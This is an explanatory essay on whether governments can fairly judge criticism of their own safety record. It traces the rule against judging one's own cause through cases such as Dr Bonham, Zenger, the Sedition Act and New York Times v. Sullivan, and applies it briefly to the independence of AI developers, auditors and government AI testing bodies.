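# Whether a government can fairly assess criticism of its own safety record

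## What does it mean for a government to judge criticism of its own safety record?

A government's safety record is what it did and failed to do to prevent harm, and the harm that followed. Disputes over such records usually begin with a complaint to the ministry concerned. Suppose that families near a state-owned reactor write to the energy ministry, which runs it, to say that leaks have made their children ill. The ministry asks its own engineers for the readings and some months later announces that the complaint is unfounded. The welfare ministry may give the same kind of answer to people who say that a benefits system wrongly stopped their payments, as may the defence ministry to soldiers who say that a weapons test injured them.

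Self-adjudication means deciding whether a complaint about one's own conduct is true. It violates the old maxim that no one should judge their own cause. The ministry in the example may still be right. Perhaps the reactor never leaked and the illnesses have some other cause. But the families have no good way to tell whether the denial is true, since the same office would issue a false one in much the same words.

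### Four decisions in one announcement

When a ministry rejects a complaint that a reactor leak made people ill, calling it unfounded, it has made four decisions. First, it has decided what happened, including whether the reactor leaked, how much, and whether the leak caused the illnesses. Second, it has decided who was at fault. This requires a standard of care as well as facts, because a leak may be the fault of an operator who ignored an alarm, a minister who cut the maintenance budget, or nobody. Third, it has decided what to publish, from the raw readings to a bare denial. Fourth, it has decided what to do, such as paying compensation, replacing a valve, closing the plant, or changing nothing.

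Making one of these decisions doesn't settle the others. A ministry can admit the leak but deny fault, or privately conclude that it was at fault and replace the valve without publishing anything. If someone else makes one of the decisions, the ministry still controls the rest. For example, if ministers ask an outside physicist to establish what happened but keep the right to edit her report, the families will read only what the ministry allows.

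A government body can make several of these decisions without judging itself. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results, shares them with the public and prescribes national standards. The agency establishes the facts, decides what to publish and determines much of the remedy, but it is assessing cars that other people built.

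### Interest, independence and impartiality

A judge is interested if they stand to gain or lose by the finding, even if they are honest. The energy ministry is interested because a finding for the families could cost it money, end careers and reduce public support for its other reactors. The interest need not be financial. The Australian Law Reform Commission, in *The Law on Judicial Bias* (2020), includes a strong commitment to a cause among the interests that may disqualify a judge.

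Some interests are too slight to matter. In Ebner, the High Court of Australia did not disqualify a judge who had a small shareholding in one of the litigants, because the outcome could not logically affect the value of the shares. As the Australian Law Reform Commission explains, the court requires anyone who alleges bias to identify what might lead the judge astray and then show how it would do so. That test is sensible outside court as well. A critic who says only that the ministry "has an interest" has met only part of it. The critic also needs to say what the ministry would lose by upholding this particular complaint, and how that loss would affect the official who signs the finding.

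A judge is independent if the judged party cannot appoint, pay, instruct, censor or dismiss them, and impartial if they are ready to find either way on the evidence. Courts draw a similar distinction. *The Valente Case* (Beaudoin, 2015) summarises a 1985 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada called impartiality a state of mind and independence a status in relation to the executive. The court named three conditions for an independent judiciary: security of tenure, financial security, and control over the administrative matters that bear directly on a judge's work. A ministry's own investigators would probably meet none of these conditions, since their superiors can move them, set their pay and assign their cases. Investigators also need protection from censorship, because an investigator often hands the report to the body that commissioned it, whereas judges normally give their rulings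 in public.

An assessor can be impartial and still know the subject well. The Australian Law Reform Commission quotes a legal textbook's phrase, "an open mind but not an empty one". An engineer who has worked on reactors for twenty years will have opinions about them, and the experience behind those opinions is a reason to appoint her.

An independent judge may still be partial. A judge whom no minister can remove may have decided long ago that people who complain about reactors are cranks. Such bias is hard to prove, so courts mostly ask only whether a fair-minded observer might suspect it. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, a set of case notes, gives an example from Scotland. Lord Hardie, while a law officer of the government, had advised Parliament that courts could not make certain orders against Scottish ministers. Later, as a judge who no longer answered to the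 government, he sat in a case that raised the same point. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the decision because of his earlier advice, although the notes find no reason to think the decision unfair.

Conversely, a judge can be dependent and still fair, and British courts have been fairly tolerant of such dependence. The Gillies case concerned a doctor who sat on a disability benefits tribunal and also examined claimants for the state agency that paid the benefits. Casemine, a case-law site, reports that the House of Lords upheld the integrity of such tribunals. Benefits and Work (2006), a publication for claimants, reported the ruling with dismay and pointed out that the doctor worked almost full time for the ministry. The Lords had decided only how the arrangement would look to a reasonable observer, which doesn't show that the doctor was fair. Still, many people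 on a ministry's payroll surely judge medical reports on their merits.

The same court set a limit in *Al-Hasan, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, decided in 2005. A prison official who had taken part when colleagues ordered a search later ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the Lords set the ruling aside. Lord Rodger, one of the judges, nonetheless remarked that prison governors were quite capable of applying the prison rules fairly, because they were committed to upholding them. Together, the two cases suggest that an adjudicator may work for the institution but may not judge an order they took part in making. That test would allow a clerk from another department to hear the families' complaint but exclude the manager who approved the reactor's maintenance schedule.

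Even if a dependent judge can be fair, independence matters because the families can check it. They cannot look into an official's mind, but they can find out who appoints and pays the official. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, came close to treating independence as unnecessary when it reviewed arbitration, the private settlement of disputes. According to CPR's *The Final Report on Proposed Reforms for the U.K. Arbitration Act 1996*, the Commission proposed no duty of independence, reasoning that a connection to the parties is irrelevant if the arbitrator is impartial. It recommended a duty of disclosure instead. That may suit two companies that agreed to arbitrate, but the families never agreed to have the ministry as their judge. *Judicial Independence*, an essay on Canadian law, treats independence as the space that keeps a judge a third party to the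 dispute, and a ministry ruling on its own reactor is not a third party.

A fair judge must be independent of the critics as well as the government. The Canadian Judicial Council says that an independent judge owes no allegiance to the government, public opinion or any party before the court. A laboratory that depends on donations from opponents of nuclear power also has a stake in what it finds.

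In free public examination, anyone may see the evidence, publish a criticism and dispute the official finding without punishment. The ministry can still judge the complaint, but its finding is no longer final. A physicist can recalculate the dose from the published readings, and a newspaper can print her figure beside the ministry's. She can't do the calculation if the readings are secret, and she may keep the result to herself if critics lose their jobs for speaking.

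### Three situations that people confuse

A government judges itself when, for example, its energy ministry rules on the safety of the ministry's own reactor. This differs from a transport regulator examining a car maker's brakes, where a government judges a company, and from a car maker testing its own brakes and declaring them safe, where a company judges itself.

Arguments about one of these cases do not carry over to the others. Even if a ministry cannot fairly judge its own reactor, that is no reason to keep it from testing private companies' brakes. Nor does a good record of catching faulty brakes show that the same officials would report a fault of their own. A car maker that clears itself has as much stake in the outcome as the ministry does, but a regulator or a court can overrule the car maker. Often nobody has the power to overrule a government except courts and a parliament, which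 may be reluctant to do so.

A government can also end up judging itself when it judges a company. For example, a regulator might test a car's brakes, find them sound and approve the car, and another ministry might then buy five thousand of them for its staff. If a driver later complains that the brakes failed, the government could uphold the complaint only by admitting that its test missed the fault, that its approval was a mistake and that it had put its own employees in dangerous cars.

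The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. From 1967 it depended for its administration on the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, so an investigator looking into a plane crash might have had to fault a rule or an inspection by the same department. In 1974 Congress removed the board from the department. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

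### The same problem with AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include systems no more than a year behind the best. These companies make safety claims, which are statements that a system lacks a dangerous ability, behaves as intended or is adequately safeguarded. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer that the testers have set up as a target. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a standard using non-public information, so an auditor may read board minutes and interview staff as well as test the model. A system card is a developer's report of its own safety tests of a model. Some system cards include outsiders' results, but the developer writes the card,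 and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

Three bodies outside the companies will come up often:

- AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the UK government's body for testing advanced AI, and it had to account for a testing incident of its own in July 2026.
- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, founded as the AI Safety Institute and known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
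- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and reviews incidents.

A government tester's independence depends on whom it is judging. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), counts governments among the third parties whose independence lends legitimacy to a test. That description fits AISI when it judges a company, since no AI developer can dismiss its staff, but not when it judges the British government, which it is part of. The essay also describes evaluators as constructive partners who help developers improve their safeguards. Once a developer has changed a safeguard on AISI's advice, criticism of the safeguard is also criticism of the advice. AISI does limit what it has to defend by saying that the science is too young for a test to certify a system as safe.

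The American centre, CAISI, is closer to the conflict that Congress removed from transport. In March 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, opened a separate office in San Francisco to promote exports of American AI. By July the office was also meant to help AI companies work directly with federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*. In June the department had temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports. None of this shows that anyone distorted a test result, but the department would have a reason to be unhappy if CAISI's scientists found a popular American model dangerous.

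### Five questions for any judge

The word "independent" therefore means little unless we know from whom and in what respect. Five questions are more informative, and they apply equally to a ministry, a company and an outside evaluator.

1. What does the judge stand to lose? For the energy ministry it is money and reputation. For an AI developer it may be a launch date: Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

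2. What can the judge see? Interested judges often do best here. The ministry has the reactor's readings, and a developer has everything about its model, while outsiders with no conflict of interest often lack the access to assess the risk. Governments can negotiate some of that access. CAISI has announced more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and says that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

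3. Has the judge the skill? Readings are no use to someone who cannot interpret them. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors can pay more and grow faster than government agencies. Several of these authors work for outside evaluators, so they are interested judges of that question. The budgets give them some support, though: ABC News puts CAISI's at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

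4. Who decides what the public gets to read? A sound finding in a locked drawer does nothing for the families near the reactor. Developers can substantially influence whether and when outsiders publish an assessment based on confidential information, according to Brundage and colleagues. Government testers can fall silent too. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026.

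5. What follows from the finding? It may close a reactor or stop a product launch, or the people concerned may simply file it. CAISI's agreements with developers speak of voluntary improvements, so a company can hear of a fault and carry on. Binding powers would change that, and they would also give a company or a minister much more reason to lean on the people who write the finding.

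## What happened when governments tried their critics in their own courts?

When a government prosecutes a critic, someone must either decide whether the criticism was true or rule that its truth doesn't matter. English and American law have handled this in several ways. In 1605, the king's own councillors could convict critics without asking whether they were right. By 1964, an American official who sued a critic could lose even if the critic was wrong.

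### Dr Bonham and the College of Physicians

The maxim that no one should judge their own case, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, comes from Roman law. *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"* (Orth, 2023) recounts an early English application. On one manor, custom allowed the lord to seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until their owner paid whatever damages the lord set. Sir Thomas Littleton, a fifteenth-century judge, objected that the lord could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of damage.

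The leading English authority is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians, to which Henry VIII had given control of the city's doctors. The College's four censors, who policed the profession, examined Bonham, judged his answers inadequate and fined him 100 shillings. He kept practising, and they fined him £10 for ignoring a summons. When he told them they had no authority over a university doctor, they sent him to prison, and he sued for false imprisonment.

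Sir Edward Coke, then chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, ruled for Bonham. His own account of the case appears in *The Selected Writings and Speeches of Sir Edward Coke* (2003). Most of his reasoning is about the wording of the College's charter. One clause forbade anyone to practise in London without a licence, at a penalty of £5 a month. Another let the censors fine and imprison doctors who practised badly. The censors had jailed Bonham for defying them, not for harming a patient, so the second clause gave them no power over him.

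Coke gave five reasons for reading the charter this way. The fourth was that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summonses, and parties because the College kept half of each £5 penalty. Coke did not decide whether Bonham was a competent doctor. The censors had examined him and may have been right to keep him away from patients, but Coke still held their stake in the penalty against them.

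Coke also claimed that judges could treat an act of Parliament as void if it was "against Common right and reason", but English law did not follow him. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s became the standard account of English law, held that if Parliament plainly made a man the judge of his own cause, no court could stop it. Orth explains that the courts also made an exception for necessity. If every available judge had a stake in a case, they heard it anyway.

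The maxim became stronger in America. In 1798 Justice Samuel Chase of the US Supreme Court wrote that no legislature could rightfully pass a law that makes a man a judge in his own cause. In 1927, in Tumey v. Ohio, the Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received part of the fine. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Judges have readily applied it to mayors and medical colleges, but they were much slower to apply it to governments that prosecuted their critics.

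### Why truth was no defence

Coke himself had helped make the rules for those prosecutions. In 1605, as Attorney General, he prosecuted a man for writing a poem that mocked two archbishops of Canterbury, one of them dead. The case came before the Star Chamber, where the king's councillors and senior judges sat without a jury. Coke's report of the case, *De Libellis Famosis*, became a foundation of the law of seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brings the government into hatred or contempt.

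Coke wrote that it was "not material" whether a libel was true. He argued that libels provoke revenge and bloodshed, and that in a settled state a person with a grievance should take it to court. He considered a libel on a magistrate worse than one on a private person because the king appointed magistrates, so anyone who called them corrupt was accusing the king of governing through corrupt men. Someone who found a libel on a private man could burn it, but a libel on a magistrate had to go to the authorities so that they could trace the author. Punishments ranged from a fine to the loss of the author's ears.

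Coke's argument has some force. Feuds could turn violent, and a court would hear both sides of a dispute that a satirical poem presented from only one. But a critic who followed the "ordinary course of Law" had to go before judges whom the king appointed and could remove, as James I removed Coke in 1616. A critic who doubted that the courts would be impartial toward the king's officials had no lawful way to make that case to the public.

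Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the ordinary courts took over the offence of seditious libel. In these courts, the jury decided only whether the defendant had published the words and whether they meant what the prosecution said they meant. The judge decided whether the words were a seditious libel. Neither had to consider whether the criticism was true.

Judges supported this arrangement because they thought the law should be the same in every town, and juries in different towns might reach different verdicts on the same pamphlet. They also thought that governments needed the protection. Chief Justice John Holt told a jury in 1704 that no government could survive if people could go unpunished for giving the public a bad opinion of it. The danger was real, since England had been through a civil war and a revolution in the previous century, but Holt's reasoning would protect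 a bad government as well as a good one.

### What juries changed

In 1735 New York's government tried John Peter Zenger, who printed a newspaper that had attacked the colony's governor, William Cosby. Cosby or his allies were involved in nearly every stage of the trial. A note printed with *A Brief Narrative of the Case and Trial of John Peter Zenger* records that the governor's council had already declared the papers false and seditious. Cosby had appointed the chief justice, James DeLancey. When Zenger's lawyers challenged that appointment, DeLancey disbarred them and gave Zenger a young lawyer who was also beholden to Cosby, according to Salem Press.

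The jury might also have favored the governor. Zenger describes how the court clerk brought in a list of 48 names he had already prepared, instead of selecting them from the register of property owners in front of both sides. Some of the men on the list held offices that the governor could take away. After Zenger's side protested, the court made the clerk use the register.

Andrew Hamilton, a Philadelphia lawyer who took over the defence, admitted that Zenger had printed the papers and offered to prove them true. The attorney general replied that the jury must therefore convict, because true papers were just as libellous. DeLancey refused to hear evidence of truth. According to New York Press' *A Poor Printer of New York*, Hamilton pointed out that the charge called the papers "false" and argued that the word must mean something. He then urged the jurors to return a general verdict, a simple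 "guilty" or "not guilty" on the whole charge, which would let them apply their own view of the law. According to Online Library of Liberty's *1736*, DeLancey instructed them otherwise, but they quickly acquitted Zenger.

The acquittal freed Zenger but did not change the law, so the next jury might still obey the judge. An English collection of trials reprinted the case with an editor's note, included in the Constitution Society's *The Trial of John Peter Zenger*, warning that the courts did not accept Hamilton's doctrines.

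Towers, in *An Enquiry into the Question* (1764), argued that English juries already had the right to decide the whole case. He pointed out that in a murder trial, the judge explains the difference between murder and manslaughter, and the jury decides which the killing was. He saw no reason to treat libel differently. If juries decided only who had published a pamphlet, the press would have only as much freedom as the judges of one court chose to allow.

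Lawyers on the other side said that words such as "false" and "malicious" in a libel charge were only formalities, like the old claim in murder charges that the devil had moved the accused. Towers quotes Judge Jeffreys, who argued in the 1680s that nobody can see another person's intentions, so a court must infer malice from the act, as it does when one man kills another without provocation. Towers had the stronger argument, because killing someone needs an excuse, whereas printing a pamphlet is innocent unless its contents make it criminal, and the jury was not allowed to judge the contents.

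The rule mattered when people accused the government of killing. In 1775 the radical clergyman John Horne announced that he had paid £50 to Benjamin Franklin's account to help the families of Americans whom the king's troops had, he wrote, murdered at Lexington and Concord. vLex's *R v Horne* reproduces the charge, which called the notice a seditious libel on the government "and the employment of his troops". Horne's accusation concerned the government's safety record, but he could be guilty whether or not it was true. A jury convicted him in 1777, and the court sentenced him to a year in prison.

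The *Libel Act 1792*, promoted in Parliament by the politician Charles James Fox, let a jury decide "the whole matter" in a libel trial. The judge still gave an opinion on the case, but could no longer require the jury to convict merely because the defendant had published the words. Truth was still no defence, although a jury could now acquit because it thought the criticism fair.

Juries did not always use this freedom to protect critics. In December 1792 a jury convicted Thomas Paine, who had already left for France, over the second part of *Rights of Man*. The government's lawyers could also ask for a special jury of wealthier men. Court officials had so much influence over the selection of these juries that Jeremy Bentham wrote a book about jury packing.

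The *Libel Act 1843*, the work of the judge and politician Lord Campbell, allowed truth as a defence if the defendant could also show that publication was for the public benefit. This protected critics of private people but not critics of the state. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, records Campbell's admission in 1844 that truth was still no defence in government prosecutions for seditious libel. He had introduced a bill to allow it in those cases too, but it did not become law. Seditious libel remained an offence in England until 2010, when Fox's act also lapsed there.

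### The Sedition Act of 1798

The United States tried both reforms together decades before Campbell's act. In July 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president, with intent to defame them or bring them into contempt. The maximum punishment was two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. Defendants could present evidence that their writing was true, and the jury decided both the law and the facts.

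The Federalists, the party of President John Adams, had a good case for the act. The country was close to war with France, whose ships were seizing American merchant vessels. Many lawyers thought federal courts could already punish seditious libel under the old English rules, in which case the act made the law milder. The Federalists also argued that lies endanger a republic more than a monarchy, because voters who believe lies about their representatives cannot choose well. They said that nobody needs the freedom to publish malicious falsehoods, and that an honest critic could prove his claims in court.

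Blackstone gave the Federalists an answer to the charge that they were destroying freedom of the press. In his view, that freedom consisted in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". An official who licenses books in advance can suppress an argument before anyone reads it, and Blackstone objected that this would make one man the judge of every controversy. Prosecution comes after the public has seen the work, and the author gets a trial. Blackstone would have punished harmful writings even if they were true. The Federalists adopted the more liberal half of his view, his opposition to prior restraint, and improved on the rest by allowing truth as a defense.

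Matthew Lyon, a Vermont congressman who opposed Adams, was the first person convicted under the act. In a letter to a newspaper, he had accused the president of "an unbounded thirst for ridiculous pomp, foolish adulation, and selfish avarice". The government also charged him with helping to publish another man's letter, which suggested that Congress should have sent Adams to a madhouse.

Matthew Lyon argued that the Sedition Act was unconstitutional, that he had meant no harm and that his statements were true. To prove his claim about President Adams's pomp, he asked the presiding judge, Justice William Paterson, whether he had dined with Adams and seen it. Paterson replied that he had occasionally dined with the president and had seen only plainness and simplicity. He told the jurors not to consider whether the act was constitutional, but to decide whether Lyon had published the words and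 whether he had meant to bring the president into disrepute. They convicted him in about an hour. The court sentenced him to four months in prison and a $1,000 fine, and his constituents re-elected him while he was in jail.

Thomas Cooper, an English-born lawyer and scientist in Pennsylvania, could more plausibly claim to be arguing about facts. In a handbill of 1799 he complained that President Adams had burdened the country with a permanent navy, threatened it with a standing army and borrowed money at eight per cent. He also accused Adams of interfering with a court to hand a sailor over to the British, who hanged him. Cooper prepared to prove all this at his trial in April 1800 and tried to call Adams as a witness. The presiding judge, Samuel Chase, who had denounced laws that make a man a judge in his own cause, refused to summon the president.

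Chase then told the jury that Cooper had to prove every charge "to the marrow", so his defence would fail if he proved only two of three assertions. Chase also disputed the claim about a standing army himself, arguing that the country could not have one because the constitution forbade Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Cooper presumably meant that the army looked likely to stay. The jury convicted him, and the court gave him six months in prison and a $400 fine.

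Juries were meant to keep the government from judging itself, but the government helped choose them. Federal marshals summoned the jurors, and the president appointed the marshals and could dismiss them. Marshals were supposed to follow each state's practice, which in some states left them considerable choice. Lyon complained that his jurors came from towns that favoured his opponents. At Chase's impeachment trial in 1805, a witness said he had heard Chase tell Virginia's marshal to strike "democrats" from a jury before another sedition trial. The marshal denied it, and the Senate acquitted Chase. It is hard to know how often anyone packed a jury, but defendants had good reason to worry when the president's appointee had summoned the jurors.

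For a long time historians counted about fourteen indictments and ten convictions under the Sedition Act. The legal historian Wendell Bird examined the court records and the papers of Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state who searched opposition newspapers for material to prosecute. Bird found roughly twice as many prosecutions. The defendants included newspaper editors, local politicians and drinkers in taverns. The additional prosecutions matter even where no conviction followed, because an editor had to find bail and pay a lawyer before any jury heard the case.

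### Madison's reply

James Madison, who had drafted the First Amendment, answered the act's defenders in an 1800 report for the Virginia legislature. He argued that letting critics defend themselves by proving their claims true did little to protect them, because political criticism mixes facts with opinions, inferences and guesses. Nobody can prove in court that a president is vain or that an army threatens liberty. Such judgments may be the most important part of the criticism, yet under the act they could send the critic to prison.

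Even plain facts were hard to prove in court. A critic's proof might depend on a witness who would not testify or a document that the government held, a problem Cooper met when he tried to question the president. Madison added that answering a government prosecution with formal proof meant trouble and expense even for a defendant who won. A printer would therefore have a reason to leave out a story he was fairly sure was true, and the public would lose true stories along with false ones.

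This was also Madison's answer to Blackstone. He called it "a mockery" to forbid laws that prevent publication while allowing laws that punish it, since the fear of punishment prevents publication too. This is a little unfair to Blackstone, because a banned book reaches no one, while Lyon's letter reached its readers and made him more popular. But Lyon was unusually stubborn, and Madison's argument was mainly about people who would read of Lyon's sentence and decide not to criticize the government.

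Madison thought the Sedition Act did most damage at elections. Voters need to compare the merits and faults of the candidates, and the act let the prosecutor punish attacks on only one side. It protected President Adams, who was running for re-election in 1800, but not his opponent, Vice President Thomas Jefferson. Congress also set the act to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began, so that a victorious opponent could not use it against the Federalists. This is strong evidence that the Federalists who wrote it understood how a government could use such a law to its own advantage. Bentham, James Mill and John Stuart Mill later made a general case for open criticism of those in power.

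Jefferson won, and pardoned the people convicted under the act. But he too disliked what the newspapers wrote about him. In 1803 he privately suggested to the governor of Pennsylvania that a few state prosecutions of the worst offenders would have a wholesome effect.

### New York Times v. Sullivan

The Supreme Court never ruled on the Sedition Act while it was in force. It returned to Madison's arguments in 1964, in a case where an official sued for damages instead of prosecuting. In 1960 the *New York Times* had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that described police action against black students in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, said the advertisement defamed him, although it did not name him.

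Some of the advertisement's details were wrong. The police had not surrounded the college campus, and they had arrested King four times, not seven. Alabama law allowed truth as a defence, but the defendant had to prove it in every detail, much as Chase had required of Cooper. A Montgomery jury awarded Sullivan $500,000, far more than any fine under the Sedition Act, and other officials were suing over the same advertisement.

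The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Justice William Brennan wrote that, although the Court had never tested the Sedition Act, the attack on it had "carried the day in the court of history". Free debate inevitably contains errors, and critics who must guarantee every fact will keep quiet even about things they believe to be true. The Court therefore held that an official who sues over criticism of official conduct must prove "actual malice". The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not depend on spite.

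The official must prove this with "convincing clarity", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The statement must also be about the official personally. Sullivan could not treat criticism of the Montgomery police as a libel on himself merely because he supervised them. Under the same rule, a minister in charge of a reactor could not sue over a claim that the reactor leaked just because the claim reflected badly on the ministry.

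Under these requirements, an honest official can lose to a newspaper that carelessly printed a falsehood, because carelessness alone is not actual malice. Justice Byron White joined the decision in Sullivan but came to regret it. He complained in 1985 that such a case could end without anyone deciding whether the story was true, leaving the official with a damaged reputation and the public with false information. He thought the Court could have protected the press by limiting damages instead, which would have let a jury rule on the truth without ruining the newspaper.

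## Does the argument against judging one's own cause hold for governments?

Justice White's worry about the Sullivan rule was that nobody might ever decide whether the story was true. A much older argument names someone who should not have the last word on it, namely the government whose conduct the story is about. Its parts come from several writers between the 1650s and the 1970s. Put together, they look like this:

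1. A judge with a stake in the outcome tends to err in its own favour.
2. A government has a stake in criticism of its safety record.
3. The government's internal procedures do not remove that stake.
4. Whoever may declare criticism false can suppress true criticism.

So a government's finding on such criticism should not be final.

5. Open discussion corrects error better than any appointed judge.

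So criticism of a government's safety record needs free public examination.

One can accept that the government's finding should not be final and still reject free public examination, because an independent tribunal could review the finding instead. If the families near the reactor took their complaint to such a tribunal, it could hear the case in private and overrule the ministry without showing the public any readings.

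John Locke's version of the argument, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), supports a tribunal of this kind rather than a free press. In section 13 of the second treatise, he says that people without a government have to judge their own quarrels, and that self-love makes them partial. A man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. Government is the remedy, but Locke adds that absolute monarchs "are but men". In sections 90 and 91, he argues that people form a society to have an authority to which anyone can appeal, and that a prince who holds all the legislative and executive power leaves his subjects with no impartial judge who can decide their complaints against him. The argument in these sections does not require anyone to publish anything, and later writers had to make the case for publication.

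### A judge with a stake tends to err in its own favour

Even Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute rule, accepted that no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause. In a passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that Vermeule quotes, he reasons that we must presume everyone acts for his own benefit. He adds that even if one party would judge perfectly well, fairness gives the other an equal claim to be the judge. Hobbes also says that an arbitrator who would gain from one side's victory has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one, so nobody is obliged to trust him.

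A stake in the outcome can also bias judges against themselves. When the delegates at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 discussed whether members of Congress should set their own pay, James Madison thought it indecent for them to help themselves to public money, while Roger Sherman feared they would pay themselves too little. Vermeule suggests that they might have set their pay too low to look disinterested. He also points out that people with a stake have the most reason to gather information and act on it. A ministry that would not survive a second leak may inspect its pipes more thoroughly than an outsider with nothing at stake.

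Sherman's fear made sense because everyone could see what Congress paid itself. A ministry's stake is more dangerous when the ministry holds the evidence. Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where the players call the lines themselves in the early rounds because referees cost too much. Each player judges the balls that land on her own side, so a player who cheats can expect her opponent to cheat back. This keeps the calls fairly honest for a while, but they become more self-serving towards the end of the match, when there is little time left to retaliate. The energy ministry has less to restrain it than a tennis player, because it makes all the calls itself and no opponent can retaliate with calls of their own.

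Governments therefore tend to judge their own cause unfairly, and the tendency is stronger where they can hide the evidence and the critic can't retaliate. We can't infer from it how often a particular ministry misjudges a particular kind of complaint.

### A government has a stake in criticism of its safety record

In October 1820 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham heard that Spain's new constitutional government was prosecuting a newspaper editor for comments on the Madrid police. Alarmed, he wrote to the Spanish people. In *On the Liberty of the Press*, he argued that rulers care more about their own happiness than about that of everyone they rule put together. He thought all human beings, not only rulers, are like this and could not survive otherwise. James Mill, his former secretary, made the same assumption in *Liberty of the Press*, an encyclopaedia article of the early 1820s.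 Mill wrote that those who profit from abuses want above all to keep people from complaining, or from knowing that they have anything to complain about.

A government is made up of many bodies with different interests, but this argument relies on a crude psychology that treats it as one person. The health ministry doesn't run the reactor, and the treasury might be glad to close it. A parliamentary committee with an ambitious chairman may be hoping for a scandal. If the health ministry's doctors examine the children, it isn't clear that the government is judging itself.

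American judges disagreed about a similar question in 1995, in Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno. Someone had sued a federal employee, and the Attorney General certified that he had been doing his job at the time, which would have made him immune. The Supreme Court said that the Attorney General would be a judge in her own cause if no court could review the certificate. The dissenters replied that at most she was favouring other federal employees. Vermeule calls the majority's description highly strained. He explains that lawyers have gradually extended the maxim from judges who are parties to the case to those with money at stake, then to those whose friends have money at stake, and finally to those with a tiny share in the interests of the government as a whole. In that last case, there may be very little to distort anyone's judgment.

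Bentham did address bodies under the same rulers. He argued that ministers see their subordinates as useful instruments, so they feel more for them than for the public, and that they may share the profit from the subordinates' wrongdoing. Political parties create a similar tie between bodies that are formally separate. In the *Federalist* essays, Madison hoped that the ambitions of rival institutions would counteract each other. Vermeule objects that officials may pursue their party's interests instead of their institution's. If one party runs both the energy ministry and the health ministry, the ministers of both could lose their jobs over a leak that one ministry concealed.

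Where government bodies really are rivals, they still need to hear about each other's faults. In *Of the Liberty of the Press*, David Hume used this need to explain why Britain had a freer press than its neighbours. Britain was part monarchy and part republic, he argued, and the republican part kept the press open because it needed a quick way to spread an alarm about the court "from one end of the kingdom to the other". On this account, dividing a government into many bodies is a reason to protect its critics, because they inform the rival bodies of each other's faults.

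The argument holds for governments only in a narrower form, because some parts of a government have a large stake in a given complaint and others have almost none. If the complaint is about a reactor's safety, the ministry that runs the reactor has a large stake, as does the cabinet that answers for the ministry. Under the test in Ebner, someone who objected to the state's geological survey assessing the complaint would have to say what the survey would lose if the reactor leaked.

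### Internal procedures do not remove the stake

Bentham anticipated the objection that a free press is needless because governments can police themselves, since ministers can dismiss incompetent officials and prosecute dishonest ones. He replied that ministers will often not want to, and that the higher an official stands, the less he has to fear from exposure and the less effort he will make. He added that prosecutions are slow, expensive and rare compared with the number of offences. Even when one goes ahead, he argued, the court's stock of facts is "very imperfect" without what a free press adds.

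Immanuel Kant's argument for public criticism doesn't assume that rulers are selfish. In the part of *On the Common Saying* (1793) directed against Hobbes, he argued that citizens must be free to say publicly which of the ruler's measures seem to them to wrong the commonwealth. Assuming that the ruler never errs or lacks information would credit him with divine inspiration. A ruler who silences his subjects also fails to learn of some wrongs that he would have corrected. Kant denied that subjects may ever resist by force, and for that reason he called freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. His argument applies better than Bentham's to a well-meaning ministry, whose internal reviewers may miss a fault because they share their colleagues' mistaken idea of how a valve works.

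Modern governments try to reduce the conflict through internal procedures. In US federal agencies, the law requires different staff to prosecute a case and to decide it. But as Vermeule points out, this rule doesn't apply to the heads of an agency, who can order an investigation, approve the charges and then decide the case. The Supreme Court allowed a comparable arrangement in Withrow v. Larkin (1975), where a state medical board investigated a doctor and could then suspend his licence. This is roughly what the College of Physicians did to Dr Bonham, but unlike Bonham, the doctor in Withrow lost. The Court thought that a general ban on the same body investigating and judging would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

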